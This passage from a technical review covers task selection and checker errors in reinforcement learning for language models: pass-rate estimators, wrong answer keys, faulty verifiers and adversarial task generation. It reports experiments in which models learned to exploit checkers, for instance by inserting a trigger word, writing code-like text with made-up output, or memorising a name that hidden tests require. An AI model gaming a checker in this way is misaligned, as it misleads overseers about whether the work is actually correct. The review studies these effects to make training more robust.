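| MoPPS | 30.0% (10 h) | 50.1% (16 h) | 48.2% (11 h) |
| Kalman filter | 31.7% (11 h) | 51.7% (17 h) | 55.6% (12 h) |

MoPPS and the Kalman filter used no more attempts than random selection. Zhu and colleagues developed the Kalman-filter method and ran the other methods themselves, so those methods' developers might have got better results. Part of the 11-point gain on the 7-billion-parameter model comes from avoiding a decline in accuracy that other methods showed during training.

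### Running estimates for each task

MoPPS keeps running counts of passes and failures for each task, both starting at 1. After a group of attempts, it multiplies the old counts by a decay factor below 1 and adds the new results. The estimated pass rate is the pass count divided by the total, and the method prioritizes tasks whose estimate is near 50%. It also adds some randomness so that it sometimes selects tasks whose pass rates are uncertain.

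With a decay factor of 0.9, for example, two passes in eight attempts give counts of 2.9 for passes and 6.9 for failures, and an estimated pass rate of 30%. If the model later passes all eight attempts, the counts become 10.6 and 6.2, and the estimate rises to 63%. This is still near the middle, although the task has probably become too easy to be useful.

The Kalman-filter method treats the pass rate as something that drifts. For each task, it stores an estimate of the log-odds of passing, ln(p/(1 − p)), and a variance P that describes how uncertain the estimate is. After every training step it raises P for all tasks, by more if the model's parameters changed more. When the model attempts a task again, the estimate moves a fraction K of the way towards the newly observed log-odds, where

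K = P / (P + R) and R = 1 / (k p(1 − p)).

R is the sampling noise from k attempts. With eight attempts and an estimated pass rate of 50%, R is 0.5. If P is also 0.5, the estimate moves halfway to the new observation. If the task hasn't been attempted for a long time and P has grown to 4.5, the estimate moves 90% of the way.

The method then picks the tasks with the highest expected p(1 − p), averaged over the uncertainty in p. A task with an estimated pass rate of 95% and almost no uncertainty scores 0.048. If the uncertainty P grows to 4, the same estimate scores about 0.08, because the true pass rate may be much lower. Tasks that once looked too easy or too hard therefore become more likely to be tried again. In a test with the smallest model, using only the central estimate instead of this average lowered accuracy by about one point.

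On MATH, the Kalman filter's predictions differed from the next measured pass rate by about 0.15 on average, compared with 0.40 for MoPPS. An error of 0.40 is very large, since always guessing 0.50 would never be off by more than 0.50.

### Predicting the pass rate before any attempt

Running estimates of pass rates are of little use when the collection is so large that the model rarely sees a task twice. Prompt Curriculum Learning (PCL) instead uses the results of recent attempts to train a second model, which predicts the pass rate from the text of a question, even if the first model has never tried it. PCL then picks questions whose predicted pass rate is near a target.

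Goldilocks RL, a method by Mahrooghi and colleagues, predicts the standard deviation √(p(1 − p)) instead of the pass rate p. For each training slot, a small selector model scores eight random questions. The method picks the highest-scoring one 80% of the time and a random one otherwise.

The choice between predicting the pass rate and the standard deviation of rewards matters when the selector's predictions are uncertain. Suppose the information available to the selector makes a question equally likely to be trivial or impossible. The best prediction of the pass rate is then 50%, which makes the question look ideal, but the best prediction of the standard deviation is zero, because it is zero in both cases. Training runs with a 7-billion-parameter model fit this explanation. PCL, which predicts the pass rate, kept the average reward closer to 0.5, but Goldilocks, which predicts the standard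 deviation, produced far fewer groups without a signal.

Mahrooghi and colleagues trained five models on OpenMathReasoning, which has over three million problems, and tested them on 5,000 others. Each method had eight processors, but PCL and Goldilocks had to use one for the selector. The last column shows how many fewer training steps Goldilocks needed to match the final accuracy of random selection.

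| Model | Random tasks | PCL | Goldilocks | Steps saved by Goldilocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 16.0% | 14.5% | 20.0% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 37.5% | 44.6% | 28% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.0% | 53.9% | 56.7% | 42% |
| Phi-4-mini (4B) | 40.1% | 38.4% | 44.3% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.3% | 50.6% | 52.6% | 49% |

PCL did worse than random selection on four of the five models, though these results again come from a competitor's reruns. On Polaris, a collection of about 50,000 problems, questions come up more often, so running estimates are more likely to work well. Goldilocks still beat random selection on every model, by 0.3 to 4.5 points, but MoPPS did best on Qwen2.5-7B, scoring 38.9% compared with 36.0% for Goldilocks.

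Some training methods already include a model that could make these predictions. In actor–critic training, a second network called the critic estimates the expected reward at each point in a solution. *S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) takes the critic's estimate before the first word of the solution and converts it to a pass rate. It then combines this pass rate with the task's history, counting it as a fixed number of extra attempts. If the critic predicts 50% and counts as eight attempts, and the model has passed one of eight real ones, the combined estimate is (1 + 4)/16, or 31%. The method accepts each candidate task with a probability that is highest when the combined estimate is 50% and never falls to zero.

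Compared with uniform sampling in otherwise identical training, this selection raised the best average score of a 35-billion-parameter model from 79.0% to 80.5% with groups of eight attempts. With a single attempt per task, the score rose from 74.4% to 76.9%. Single attempts don't form groups that could all pass or all fail, so the benefit of middling tasks isn't limited to avoiding wasted groups. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, both gains were only 0.2 points. Shen and colleagues didn't measure how much results vary between training runs. Selection itself takes little computation once there is a critic, but the whole method takes 27–40% more time per step than the version of GRPO they compared it with.

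### Faster training or a better model

A model that learns faster will be ahead at any point before the slower one levels off, even if both would eventually reach the same accuracy. Gains at a fixed number of steps therefore don't show whether task selection produces a better final model.

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *DARE*, tested this more directly. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with random selection and with six selective methods, each of which estimated difficulty differently and chose tasks with an estimated pass rate of 50%. Most of the selective runs learned faster, in both steps and hours. Random selection finished at 67.4% on a test of 500 maths problems, and the selective methods finished between 67.9% and 69.8%. These differences are small, since the sampling error of one score on 500 problems is about two points. On the hardest fifth of the difficulty scale, random selection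 scored 45.5%, and the selective methods ranged from 43.3% to 49.0%. The models' solutions were about as long as before, so selection didn't reduce the compute needed to use them.

Goldilocks has stronger evidence of a lasting gain. Its advantage persisted through long training runs, and when Mahrooghi and colleagues repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-1.5B with four random starting points, it averaged 44.5% against 40.3% for random selection, with standard deviations well under one point. But random selection takes a long time to cover three million problems, so it might have caught up with more training. There is good evidence that selection speeds up training, but much weaker evidence that selection alone raises the accuracy a model can eventually reach.

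### How reliable a pass rate is

All these methods except sampling and discarding depend on pass rates estimated from a few attempts. The standard error of an estimate from k attempts is √(p(1 − p)/k), where p is the true pass rate. With eight attempts, the standard error is 0.18 when the true pass rate is 50% and 0.11 when it is 10%. At a true pass rate of 10%, the model will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time.

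In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) studied how estimating pass rates from few attempts affects lists of hard tasks. They tested Qwen2.5-0.5B on 1,023 problems from MATH and called a task hard if the model passed at most 10% of its attempts. With eight attempts, a task is labeled hard only if every attempt fails. A task with a true pass rate of 20% then has a 17% chance of being wrongly labeled hard, and one with a true pass rate of 5% has a 34% chance of wrongly being left off the list.

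Agreement between two lists here is the number of tasks on both divided by the number on at least one. A statistical model fitted to 128 attempts per task gave the figures below. The last column converts them into the overlap between two lists of 100 tasks.

| Attempts per task | Agreement | Tasks in common, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 | 77 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 84 |
| 40 | 0.81 | 90 |
| 128 | 0.88 | 93 |
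| 242 | 0.90 | 95 |

Chakma and colleagues fixed the model's predictions for 40 and 64 attempts before collecting the data, and these were slightly too low but within the stated margins. The figure for 242 attempts is an extrapolation. At 242 attempts per task, measuring 1,023 tasks once would take about 248,000 attempts, nearly as many as Zhu and colleagues used for a whole training run. The numbers depend on how many tasks lie close to the threshold, so they would differ for other models and data sets.

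Combining several noisy lists may not help, and pooling all the attempts into one estimate per task is more reliable. With 128 attempts in total, pooling gave an agreement of 0.88, compared with 0.79 when Chakma and colleagues split the attempts into four blocks and required a "hard" result in each. The result of combining lists also depends heavily on the rule used. An earlier study used five training runs to identify "unlearnable" tasks, which improve very little even though the model sometimes passes them, and excluded any task that earned no reward in at least one run. Applied to Chakma's data, this rule leaves 74 tasks, while excluding only those that earned no reward in all five runs leaves 228.

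Rewards on the supposedly unlearnable tasks did rise more slowly, at about a third of the rate on the comparison tasks. These tasks produced mixed groups less often, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, because over a fifth of them had at least as many mixed groups as the average comparison task and still improved slowly. The rewards in a mixed group differ, but the model may not be able to learn much from the difference.

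Unreliable pass-rate estimates may do less harm when selecting training tasks than when listing hard tasks. The curve p(1 − p) is nearly flat in the middle, so a task with a 32% pass rate still has 87% of the maximum variance, and being off by one standard error in that range makes little difference. Chakma and colleagues compared two selection rules, one that removed 5% of the usable training signal and one that removed 28%, and the models differed by less than one point in accuracy. The experiment was too small to rule out differences of that size, and it covered only one small model.

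### A target that moves

The convergence results for boosting and SGD assume a fixed set of examples. But pass rates change as the model learns, partly because of which tasks were selected. McKenzie and colleagues emphasise that training on one task can change the pass rates of related tasks. For instance, practice on quadratic equations may make cubic equations easier without changing the stored pass-rate estimates for them.

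Zhou and colleagues found that the existing estimators they tested had an average error above 0.25, and that this error began to grow after about 40 training steps. Measuring the same model twice with fresh attempts gave a difference of about 0.17, so sampling noise explains only part of the error.

When a trainer neglects a task, its pass-rate estimate becomes outdated, and the model may lose a skill that it no longer practises. If the trainer drops a task at a 95% pass rate and the rate falls to 60%, nobody notices the change until the model tries the task again. Prioritised level replay therefore reserves part of its sampling for levels that the agent hasn't played recently. A level last played 900 episodes ago gets nine times as much of this share as one played 100 episodes ago. Goldilocks instead relies on its random choices to return to neglected tasks, though removing them barely changed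 its final accuracy (44.3% compared with 44.6%). Stored attempts also go out of date, and *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accounts for this when adapting prioritised replay to language models.

Zhou and colleagues correct old results instead of discarding them. They weight each stored attempt by the current model's probability of producing it, divided by the original model's probability. If a stored pass has a weight of 2 and a stored failure a weight of 0.5, the estimated pass rate is 2/2.5, or 80%. They cap the weights to keep a few attempts from dominating the estimate. Under their assumptions, the estimate's error with K stored attempts is at most the sum of a term that shrinks like 1/√K and a term caused by the cap.

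That theorem concerns the estimate for one task at one moment. It doesn't show that the policy converges or that it ends up better than it would have with randomly chosen tasks. The theory behind the other methods has similar limits. Mahrooghi and colleagues bound the size of a single update. The Kalman filter assumes that log-odds drift at random, with no tendency to rise, although the purpose of training is to raise them. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) notes that the original prioritised level replay has no robustness guarantee, and modifies the method to provide one.

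Selection also changes what the model optimises because these methods, unlike prioritised replay, don't scale down the updates from tasks they choose more often. As long as the checker is right, each update still tends to raise the pass rate of the task it came from. But if two tasks compete for the model's capacity, the one with the middling pass rate has more influence on training.

Tasks that the model never passes have no effect on training. They stay unsolved unless practice on related tasks helps or the trainer allows more attempts. At a pass rate of 1%, eight attempts have an 8% chance of producing a mix of passes and failures, while 64 attempts have a 47% chance. The full method in *DARE* makes more attempts at tasks it estimates to be hard, and saves computation by making fewer at easy ones.

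## Wrong answer keys and faulty checkers

A pass rate is only as reliable as the checker, even when it is measured over many attempts. A checker makes a false negative when it rejects correct work and a false positive when it accepts incorrect work. A wrong answer key causes both, because the checker rejects the correct answer and accepts the wrong one in the key.

Simple checkers that compare a final answer with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. Most of these had been rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation. Language models used as checkers tend to accept too many wrong answers. On one set of maths problems, such a checker had a false-positive rate of 33.6% and a false-negative rate of 16.2%.

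### What these errors do to pass-rate selection

Suppose a model gives the true answer on 70% of its attempts at a task and one particular wrong answer on 20%. If the answer key lists that wrong answer as correct, the measured pass rate is 20%, and a group of eight attempts has an 83% chance of containing both passes and failures. Selection methods will therefore keep the task, and training on it makes the wrong answer more likely. As the pass rate rises towards 50%, the task gets higher priority. If the key instead lists an answer the model never gives, the pass rate is zero and selection methods drop the task.

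Checker errors can also raise or lower a task's priority. If a checker rejects every correct solution, the pass rate is zero. If it rejects only fractions, and the model writes half of its answers as fractions, a task the model always solves has a pass rate of 50%. That gives the task the highest priority, but the model can learn only to write decimals from it. A checker that accepts everything produces a pass rate of 100%, so the task looks learnt. If it accepts one faulty shortcut that the model takes half the time, the task looks ideal for training.

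Random errors pull pass rates towards the middle. The measured pass rate is p = (1 − ρ₁)a + ρ₀(1 − a), where *a* is the share of attempts that are really correct, ρ₀ is the false-positive rate and ρ₁ is the false-negative rate. The table uses a ρ₀ of 10% and a ρ₁ of 20%.

| Attempts really correct | Measured pass rate | Reward variance, as measured | Reward variance, perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|
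| 0% | 10% | 0.090 | 0 |
| 5% | 13.5% | 0.117 | 0.048 |
| 50% | 45% | 0.248 | 0.250 |
| 95% | 76.5% | 0.180 | 0.048 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.160 | 0 |

The model has nothing left to learn from a task it always solves, yet the task's variance stays at 64% of the maximum throughout training.

These effects on selection are inferences from the arithmetic. Most experiments with wrong keys and faulty checkers don't vary how the trainer chooses tasks, so they measure how the errors affect a model that trains on them but can't show how often a selection method would pick the affected tasks.

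### Active and inactive labels

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, distinguish inactive wrong labels, which the model has no chance of producing, from active ones, which it has some chance of producing. In ordinary classification, every wrong label contributes to the loss. In RLVR, an inactive label gives every attempt the same reward, so it wastes computation without teaching the model anything false, whereas an active label rewards the attempts that match it.

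In practice the boundary depends on the number of attempts, since a language model gives almost any answer some tiny probability. If the model gives the wrong answer once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight attempts will almost never include it, but a group of 64 will about 6% of the time.

A model may learn the true answers even when some labels in its training data are wrong. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with half the labels wrong and looked at the model's most common answer to each question. At first, these answers became more accurate at a similar rate on correctly and wrongly labelled questions. Later, accuracy on the wrongly labelled questions fell behind. Image classifiers go through a similar early phase before they memorise wrong labels.

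The proposed explanation is that practice on correctly labelled questions also helps with the others. Yang and colleagues prove a version of this, assuming that the model starts out more likely to give the true answer than the wrong label. The true answer then keeps gaining on the wrong one as long as the share of wrong labels stays below

γG_c / (γG_c + G_n).

Here γ measures how much a step on a correctly labelled question helps on a wrongly labelled one. G_c and G_n are the average strengths of the updates from correctly and wrongly labelled questions, respectively. If G_c and G_n are equal and γ is 0.5, the limit is one third.

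### Replacing suspect labels

Their remedy, online label refinement, uses this early progress to replace labels during training. After about five passes over the data, it replaces a question's label with the model's most common answer if two conditions hold:

1. The share of attempts that give the most common answer has been rising, with a fitted slope above 0.05 per pass.
2. The current most common answer is also the one that has been most common in the largest number of passes.

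Suppose the same answer was the most common in all five passes, with 25%, 37.5%, 50%, 50% and 62.5% of the attempts. The slope is 0.0875 per pass, so this answer becomes the new label.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 800 maths questions. For inactive noise, they replaced correct labels with strings the model was unlikely to produce. For active noise, they used incorrect answers that the model had just generated, so every wrong label matched at least one attempt. The table shows average accuracy on six maths tests, which was 24.8% before training.

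| Wrong labels | Inactive | Inactive, refined | Active | Active, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 44.9% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 44.4% | 37.0% | 38.7% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 44.9% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 38.9% | 35.0% | 37.2% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

With 90% inactive noise, only 80 questions had correct labels, but training still raised accuracy by 11 points, whereas the same proportion of active noise left the model worse than it started. At 50%, the two kinds of noise did almost equal damage on the maths tests, but active noise did more on three tests of science and general reasoning, where accuracy was 49.1%, compared with 57.2% for inactive noise.

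Refinement helped at every noise rate, but with active noise it did better at 50% than at 30%, which suggests results vary a good deal between runs. In the run with 50% active noise, over 90% of the replacement labels were correct. Dropping either condition reduced that share by about 20 points.

The method can also overwrite a correct label, because a misconception that becomes steadily more common in the model's answers meets both conditions. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the true answer starts out ahead, but that may not hold for the hardest questions.

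An older remedy for wrong labels, keeping only low-loss examples, did much worse. DivideMix treats such examples as correctly labelled, but keeping only them lowered accuracy from 35.5% to 18.1% under 50% active noise. In RLVR, a low loss often means that every attempt received the same reward, so the rule selects questions the model can learn little from.

### How much noise training can tolerate

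Two studies from 2025 suggested that RLVR barely needs correct answers. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answers that were supposedly all wrong, and it came within 5% of the accuracy reached with correct answers on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and their model still reached 72.0% on the same test, compared with 75.9% without the reversals.

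Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked the answers marked wrong in Shao's data. They had GPT-5 Pro list all the valid answers to each question, used a symbolic checker and GPT-5 to compare the marked answers with the lists, and reviewed samples by hand. At least 16.4% of the answers marked wrong were right. They had been marked wrong because either the original key listed only one of several valid answers or the original checker didn't recognise an equivalent form.

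After removing these, they trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 questions. It scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than with correct keys, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on other competition tests. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the right format. Averaged over five tests, the loss fell from 9.8 points with 100% wrong keys to 1.5 points with 10%.

The wrong keys were active labels because they were the model's own earlier mistakes. During training, the model's average reward was 149% higher with the wrong keys than with correct ones, so anyone watching only the pass rate would have concluded that the wrong keys worked better.

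Zhu and Kang also trained with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as answer keys, which left the model 7 to 28 points below where it started. This seems to conflict with Yang's results, since most random numbers are inactive labels. But when every key is random, the model is rewarded only for lucky matches, so it may learn to guess. Yang's training also included questions with correct labels, which would have discouraged guessing.

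Correcting human errors can also improve training. Zhu and Kang found and corrected errors in 372 (62%) of 600 tasks from BIRD, a collection in which a model translates questions into database queries. Five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher after training on the corrected version.

Their study also comes closest to testing pass-rate selection under wrong keys. With half the keys wrong, they tried five alternatives to GRPO, including DAPO and TIS, which sample and discard. None was consistently better than GRPO, and all five finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained with correct keys. This fits the prediction that discarding uniform groups doesn't remove active labels. But DAPO and TIS also change other parts of training, and the study didn't include methods that aim for a particular pass rate.

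### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Unlike a wrong key, which affects one question, a faulty checker can reward the same bad habit on every question. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied this using sums of three to six decimal numbers, where they knew the exact answers and could add whatever errors they chose to the checker. The table shows the final accuracy of two models, which started at 21% and 16%.

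| Checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Randomly accepts 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Randomly rejects 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects a common way of formatting formulas | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

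Random errors mostly slowed training, though OLMo lost 13.5 points when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. Rejections that followed a consistent pattern did little lasting harm because the models learned to avoid them. Even a checker that rejected everything in English only delayed training, because Qwen switched to Chinese and OLMo got past the language detector by adding repeated English words.

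Consistent false positives did the most damage. When the checker accepted anything containing "Certainly", the models began their solutions with that word but mostly reasoned correctly. When it accepted "python", they wrote program-like text and then made up its output.

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by how often the habit initially appears and how it correlates with correct work. They measure this correlation by averaging the group-relative scores that a perfect checker would give to attempts containing the trigger. In runs with three-word triggers, "to the result" had a positive average (0.27) and appeared in 12% of attempts, and accuracy levelled off at 68%. "Reason step by" was about as common but had a negative average (−0.13), and accuracy collapsed to 2%. "Let me verify" had a similar negative average (−0.14) but appeared in only 6% of attempts. The model stopped using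 it and reached 89% accuracy.

A checker's initial error rate poorly predicts the eventual harm. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the true value made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but the models trained with it did worse.

With the 10% tolerance, the checker accepted nearly every attempt by about step 50. A selection method would then treat the tasks as learnt and drop them, although the model was still getting many answers wrong. Using an error-free checker on every tenth step was enough to make this kind of plateau temporary. Preventing the "python" collapse required one on every second step.

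### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement over noise comes from mixing different kinds of error. A correct attempt earns an average reward of 1 − ρ₁, and an incorrect one earns ρ₀. The difference is

J = 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁.

If errors are random and J is positive, correct attempts still receive higher rewards on average than incorrect ones, so training moves in the right direction but more slowly. Reversing 40% of rewards gives J = 0.2, and reversing 50% gives J = 0. Gupta and Joshi point out that Lv's model still learned at 40% but not at 50%.

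The same formula shows why a wrong key is worse than random noise. The checker rejects every correct answer to that question, so ρ₁ is 1 and J equals −ρ₀. If the label is inactive, J is zero and the model learns nothing from the question; if it is active, J is negative and training favours the wrong answer. The average J over a data set can therefore be positive even when some questions train the model towards wrong answers. Lv's reversed questions also did this, but they rewarded all wrong answers equally, whereas each of Zhu and Kang's keys rewarded a single mistake that the model already tended to make.

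J doesn't fully explain how reward errors affect training. In Lv's study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of rewards reversed, although J was 0.4. In another study, which used a fixed training length and a penalty for moving far from the original model, random errors lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points.

Some of the apparent tolerance of noise may come from what the model already knew. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, but Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers still disagree about how much of the gains memorisation explains. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, so general claims about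 how much noise RLVR tolerates are based on a narrow range of models.

### Flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified

These faults also arise in programming tasks outside controlled experiments. In the February 2026 audit from the first section, OpenAI found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model often failed. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required particular code details that the task description didn't mention, as with `get_annotation`. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description didn't mention. For example, one task described a single bug in a function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. Models often fixed the described bug and then failed the tests for the other two.

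SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark, and the audit didn't measure how training on such tasks affects a model. But RLVR for programming also uses hidden tests to decide whether an attempt passes, and tests written for one fix can reject other correct fixes in training as well as in evaluation. Gupta and Joshi also report that an automated attacker found incorrect fixes that passed the tests on 28.5% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks, and on at least 25% of tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection built for training.

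The 138 tasks included some that o3 never solved and others it solved only sometimes. A trainer who selects by pass rate would drop the first group and keep the second. A flawed task would be kept if the model occasionally guesses the name the tests require, and training would then reward the guess.

Models may also have memorized a name that the tests require but the task description omits. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the model recalled in its reasoning from a later version of the software. A rising pass rate on a flawed task can therefore reflect memory more than skill.

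OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after judging about 30% of its tasks broken. In OpenAI's second audit, human engineers found that 9.4% of all tasks had tests that covered too little of the requested feature, while an automated process supervised by researchers found this problem in 4.1%. False positives may be easier to overlook than false negatives, since people have no obvious reason to investigate an attempt that passes.

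### Correcting rewards for known error rates

If the checker's error rates are known, a trainer can adjust the rewards instead of repairing the checker. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, replace the observed reward r, which is 0 or 1, with

r̂ = (r − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁).

Suppose the checker accepts 10% of incorrect attempts (ρ₀) and rejects 20% of correct ones (ρ₁). An accepted attempt then gets a reward of 1.286, and a rejected one gets −0.143. Correct attempts average 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1, and incorrect attempts average 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0, which are the rewards a perfect checker would give.

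The formula assumes that ρ₀ + ρ₁ is below 1, that both rates are known, and that neither rate varies by question or answer. Its corrected rewards also become more extreme as J shrinks. If both error rates are 40%, an accepted attempt gets 3 and a rejected one gets −2, so the updates are much noisier.

In GRPO, the correction has no effect if the trainer applies it before computing the group-relative scores, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. With two passes in eight attempts, for example, the scores are +1.73 and −0.58 with or without the correction. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values directly in the update instead of the group-relative scores.

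Their second method needs only the false-negative rate, ρ₁. It multiplies an attempt's gradient by ρ₁ if the checker accepts the attempt and by ρ₁ − 1 if the checker rejects it. With the same error rates as before, the multipliers are 0.2 and −0.8, which average to zero for correct attempts and −0.7 for incorrect ones. The model therefore learns by making incorrect attempts less likely, and the average update points in the same direction as it would with a perfect checker.

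To estimate ρ₁ during training, the method has a small language model recheck a random sample of rejected attempts. Suppose the checker accepts 400 attempts and rejects 600, and the language model overturns 10 of 60 sampled rejections. That suggests the checker wrongly rejected 100 of 500 correct attempts (the 400 it accepted plus those 100), so ρ₁ is 20%. The calculation assumes that every accepted attempt is correct and that the language model's decisions are right.

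With a real rule-based checker, this raised average accuracy on six maths tests by 1.4 to 2.4 points across four models. Both corrections also worked when Cai and colleagues relaxed the assumption that the checker's error rates are constant. In one experiment, the checker rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, and accepted 20% of incorrect answers. Uncorrected training lowered accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%.

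Neither formula can repair a wrong key. If half the keys are wrong, the overall false-negative rate may be 50%, but it is 0% on some questions and 100% on others. Zhu and Kang gave the second method the true noise rates, but it still did no better than plain GRPO when half the maths keys were wrong, and it didn't consistently help on BIRD.

The same formula could in principle correct pass rates before the trainer selects tasks. If the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, a measured pass rate of 80% becomes (0.8 − 0.1)/0.7 = 100%, so the trainer would drop the task as learnt. The correction also magnifies sampling noise. With eight attempts, the standard error rises from 14 to 20 percentage points, so a task would need about twice as many attempts for the same precision.

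## Models that generate tasks from another model's failures

The selection methods for reinforcement learning described so far need a stock of tasks, which a second model can add to. One model, called the maker here, produces a task. Another, the solver, attempts it, and a checker scores the attempts. Training rewards the solver for passing and the maker according to how the solver did. Paid writers did the maker's job in Adversarial NLI, but a model can write thousands of tasks that nobody reads, so the kind of tasks it produces depends almost entirely on what it is rewarded for.

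### Why failure alone is a bad reward

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) studied models that build mazes for another model to solve. The maker places the start, the goal and the walls, and the solver must find the goal while seeing only the nearby cells. If the maker gets more reward when the solver scores less, it does best by walling off the goal. In another experiment, the maker applied forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once the researchers let the maker push at full strength, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training.

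Their method, PAIRED, rewards the maker for regret instead. Regret is the best score any solver could achieve on a task minus the score the learner gets. Nobody knows the best achievable score on a new maze, so PAIRED trains a second solver alongside the learner and uses its score as an estimate. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1:

| Maze | Learner | Second solver | Maker's reward for failure | Maker's reward for regret |
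|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learnable | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

If a maze-generating model is rewarded whenever the learner fails, it builds impossible mazes. Rewarding it for regret, the amount by which a second solver outscores the learner, leads it to build learnable mazes instead. If the second solver scores 0.9 on a maze, regret shrinks to zero as the learner's score approaches 0.9, and the generator has to build a harder maze. If scores include a bonus for speed, the generator earns the most from the easiest maze that the learner still fails. For example, if the learner fails both a short maze and a long one, and the second solver scores 0.9 on the short maze and 0.6 on the long one, the short maze earns more.

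Dennis and colleagues tested the learners on mazes designed by people. PAIRED's learners solved 40% of trials in one difficult maze and 18% in another. Learners trained against a maze maker rewarded when they failed solved 10% of trials in the first maze and none in the second. Learners trained on random layouts solved none in either.

The regret estimate depends on the second solver's ability. If a maze is possible but neither solver can finish it, the estimate is zero and the maker gets no reward for building it. Luck can also inflate the estimate, because PAIRED subtracts the learner's average score from the second solver's best score over several attempts. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an attempt scores 0 or 1. Both solvers average 0.5, but the best of the second solver's four attempts scores 1 with probability 15/16. The estimated regret therefore averages about 0.44, although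 the true regret is zero.

### What an equilibrium would guarantee

PAIRED is a game in which the maker and the second solver try to raise the regret and the learner tries to lower it. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Dennis and colleagues prove that the learner's largest regret over all the environments the maker can build is as small as possible if the game is in equilibrium and the maker and second solver couldn't gain even by changing their strategies together.

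If successes score well above failures and some policy solves every solvable maze, this guarantee means that the learner in such an equilibrium also solves every solvable maze. Suppose successes score between 0.8 and 1, and failures between 0 and 0.1. The policy that solves every solvable maze has a regret of at most 0.2 in any maze. A policy that fails a solvable maze has a regret of at least 0.7 there, so it can't have the smallest worst-case regret.

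If the maker and second solver could gain by changing their strategies together, the theory guarantees only that the learner does at least as well as the second solver in every environment, which is a weak guarantee if the second solver performs poorly.

Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that training may never reach an equilibrium. Each of the three models adjusts to opponents that are also changing, so they may cycle, as AdaBoost's weights often do.

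Learning can stall even in equilibrium. Suppose a maze has two identical doors with the goal behind one of them, and the learner has time to try only one. The best policy for each maze opens the right door and scores 1, but a learner that can't see the goal averages 0.5, so its regret stays at 0.5 however long it trains. Once the regret on every other maze is below 0.5, the maker gets the most reward by building only two-door mazes, and the learner gets no practice on the others. Similarly, in group DRO, a group with noisy labels ends up with most of the weight.

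Many later methods do without the second solver and estimate regret from the learner's own records. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested two of these estimates on 2,500 levels of a robot-navigation game, spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 100%. One, called MaxMC, subtracts the learner's predicted score from the highest score it has had on the level. It was unrelated to learnability, which they measured by p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, and it rose slightly with the success rate. The other, based on how far results exceeded the learner's predictions, was weakly related to learnability but varied so much that levels the learner had already mastered still got high priority.

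Rutherford and colleagues suspect the problem comes from the learner's predictions. If the learner always scores 1 on a level but predicts 0.6, MaxMC is 0.4 even though the true regret is zero. A level it solves half the time, with the same prediction, also gets 0.4. When they could compute regret exactly, choosing levels by regret worked well, so the problem is in the estimates. They got better results in four environments with a simpler method. They tested the learner on thousands of random levels, kept those with the highest p(1 − p), where p is the learner's success rate, and mixed them with random ones.

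### Absolute Zero

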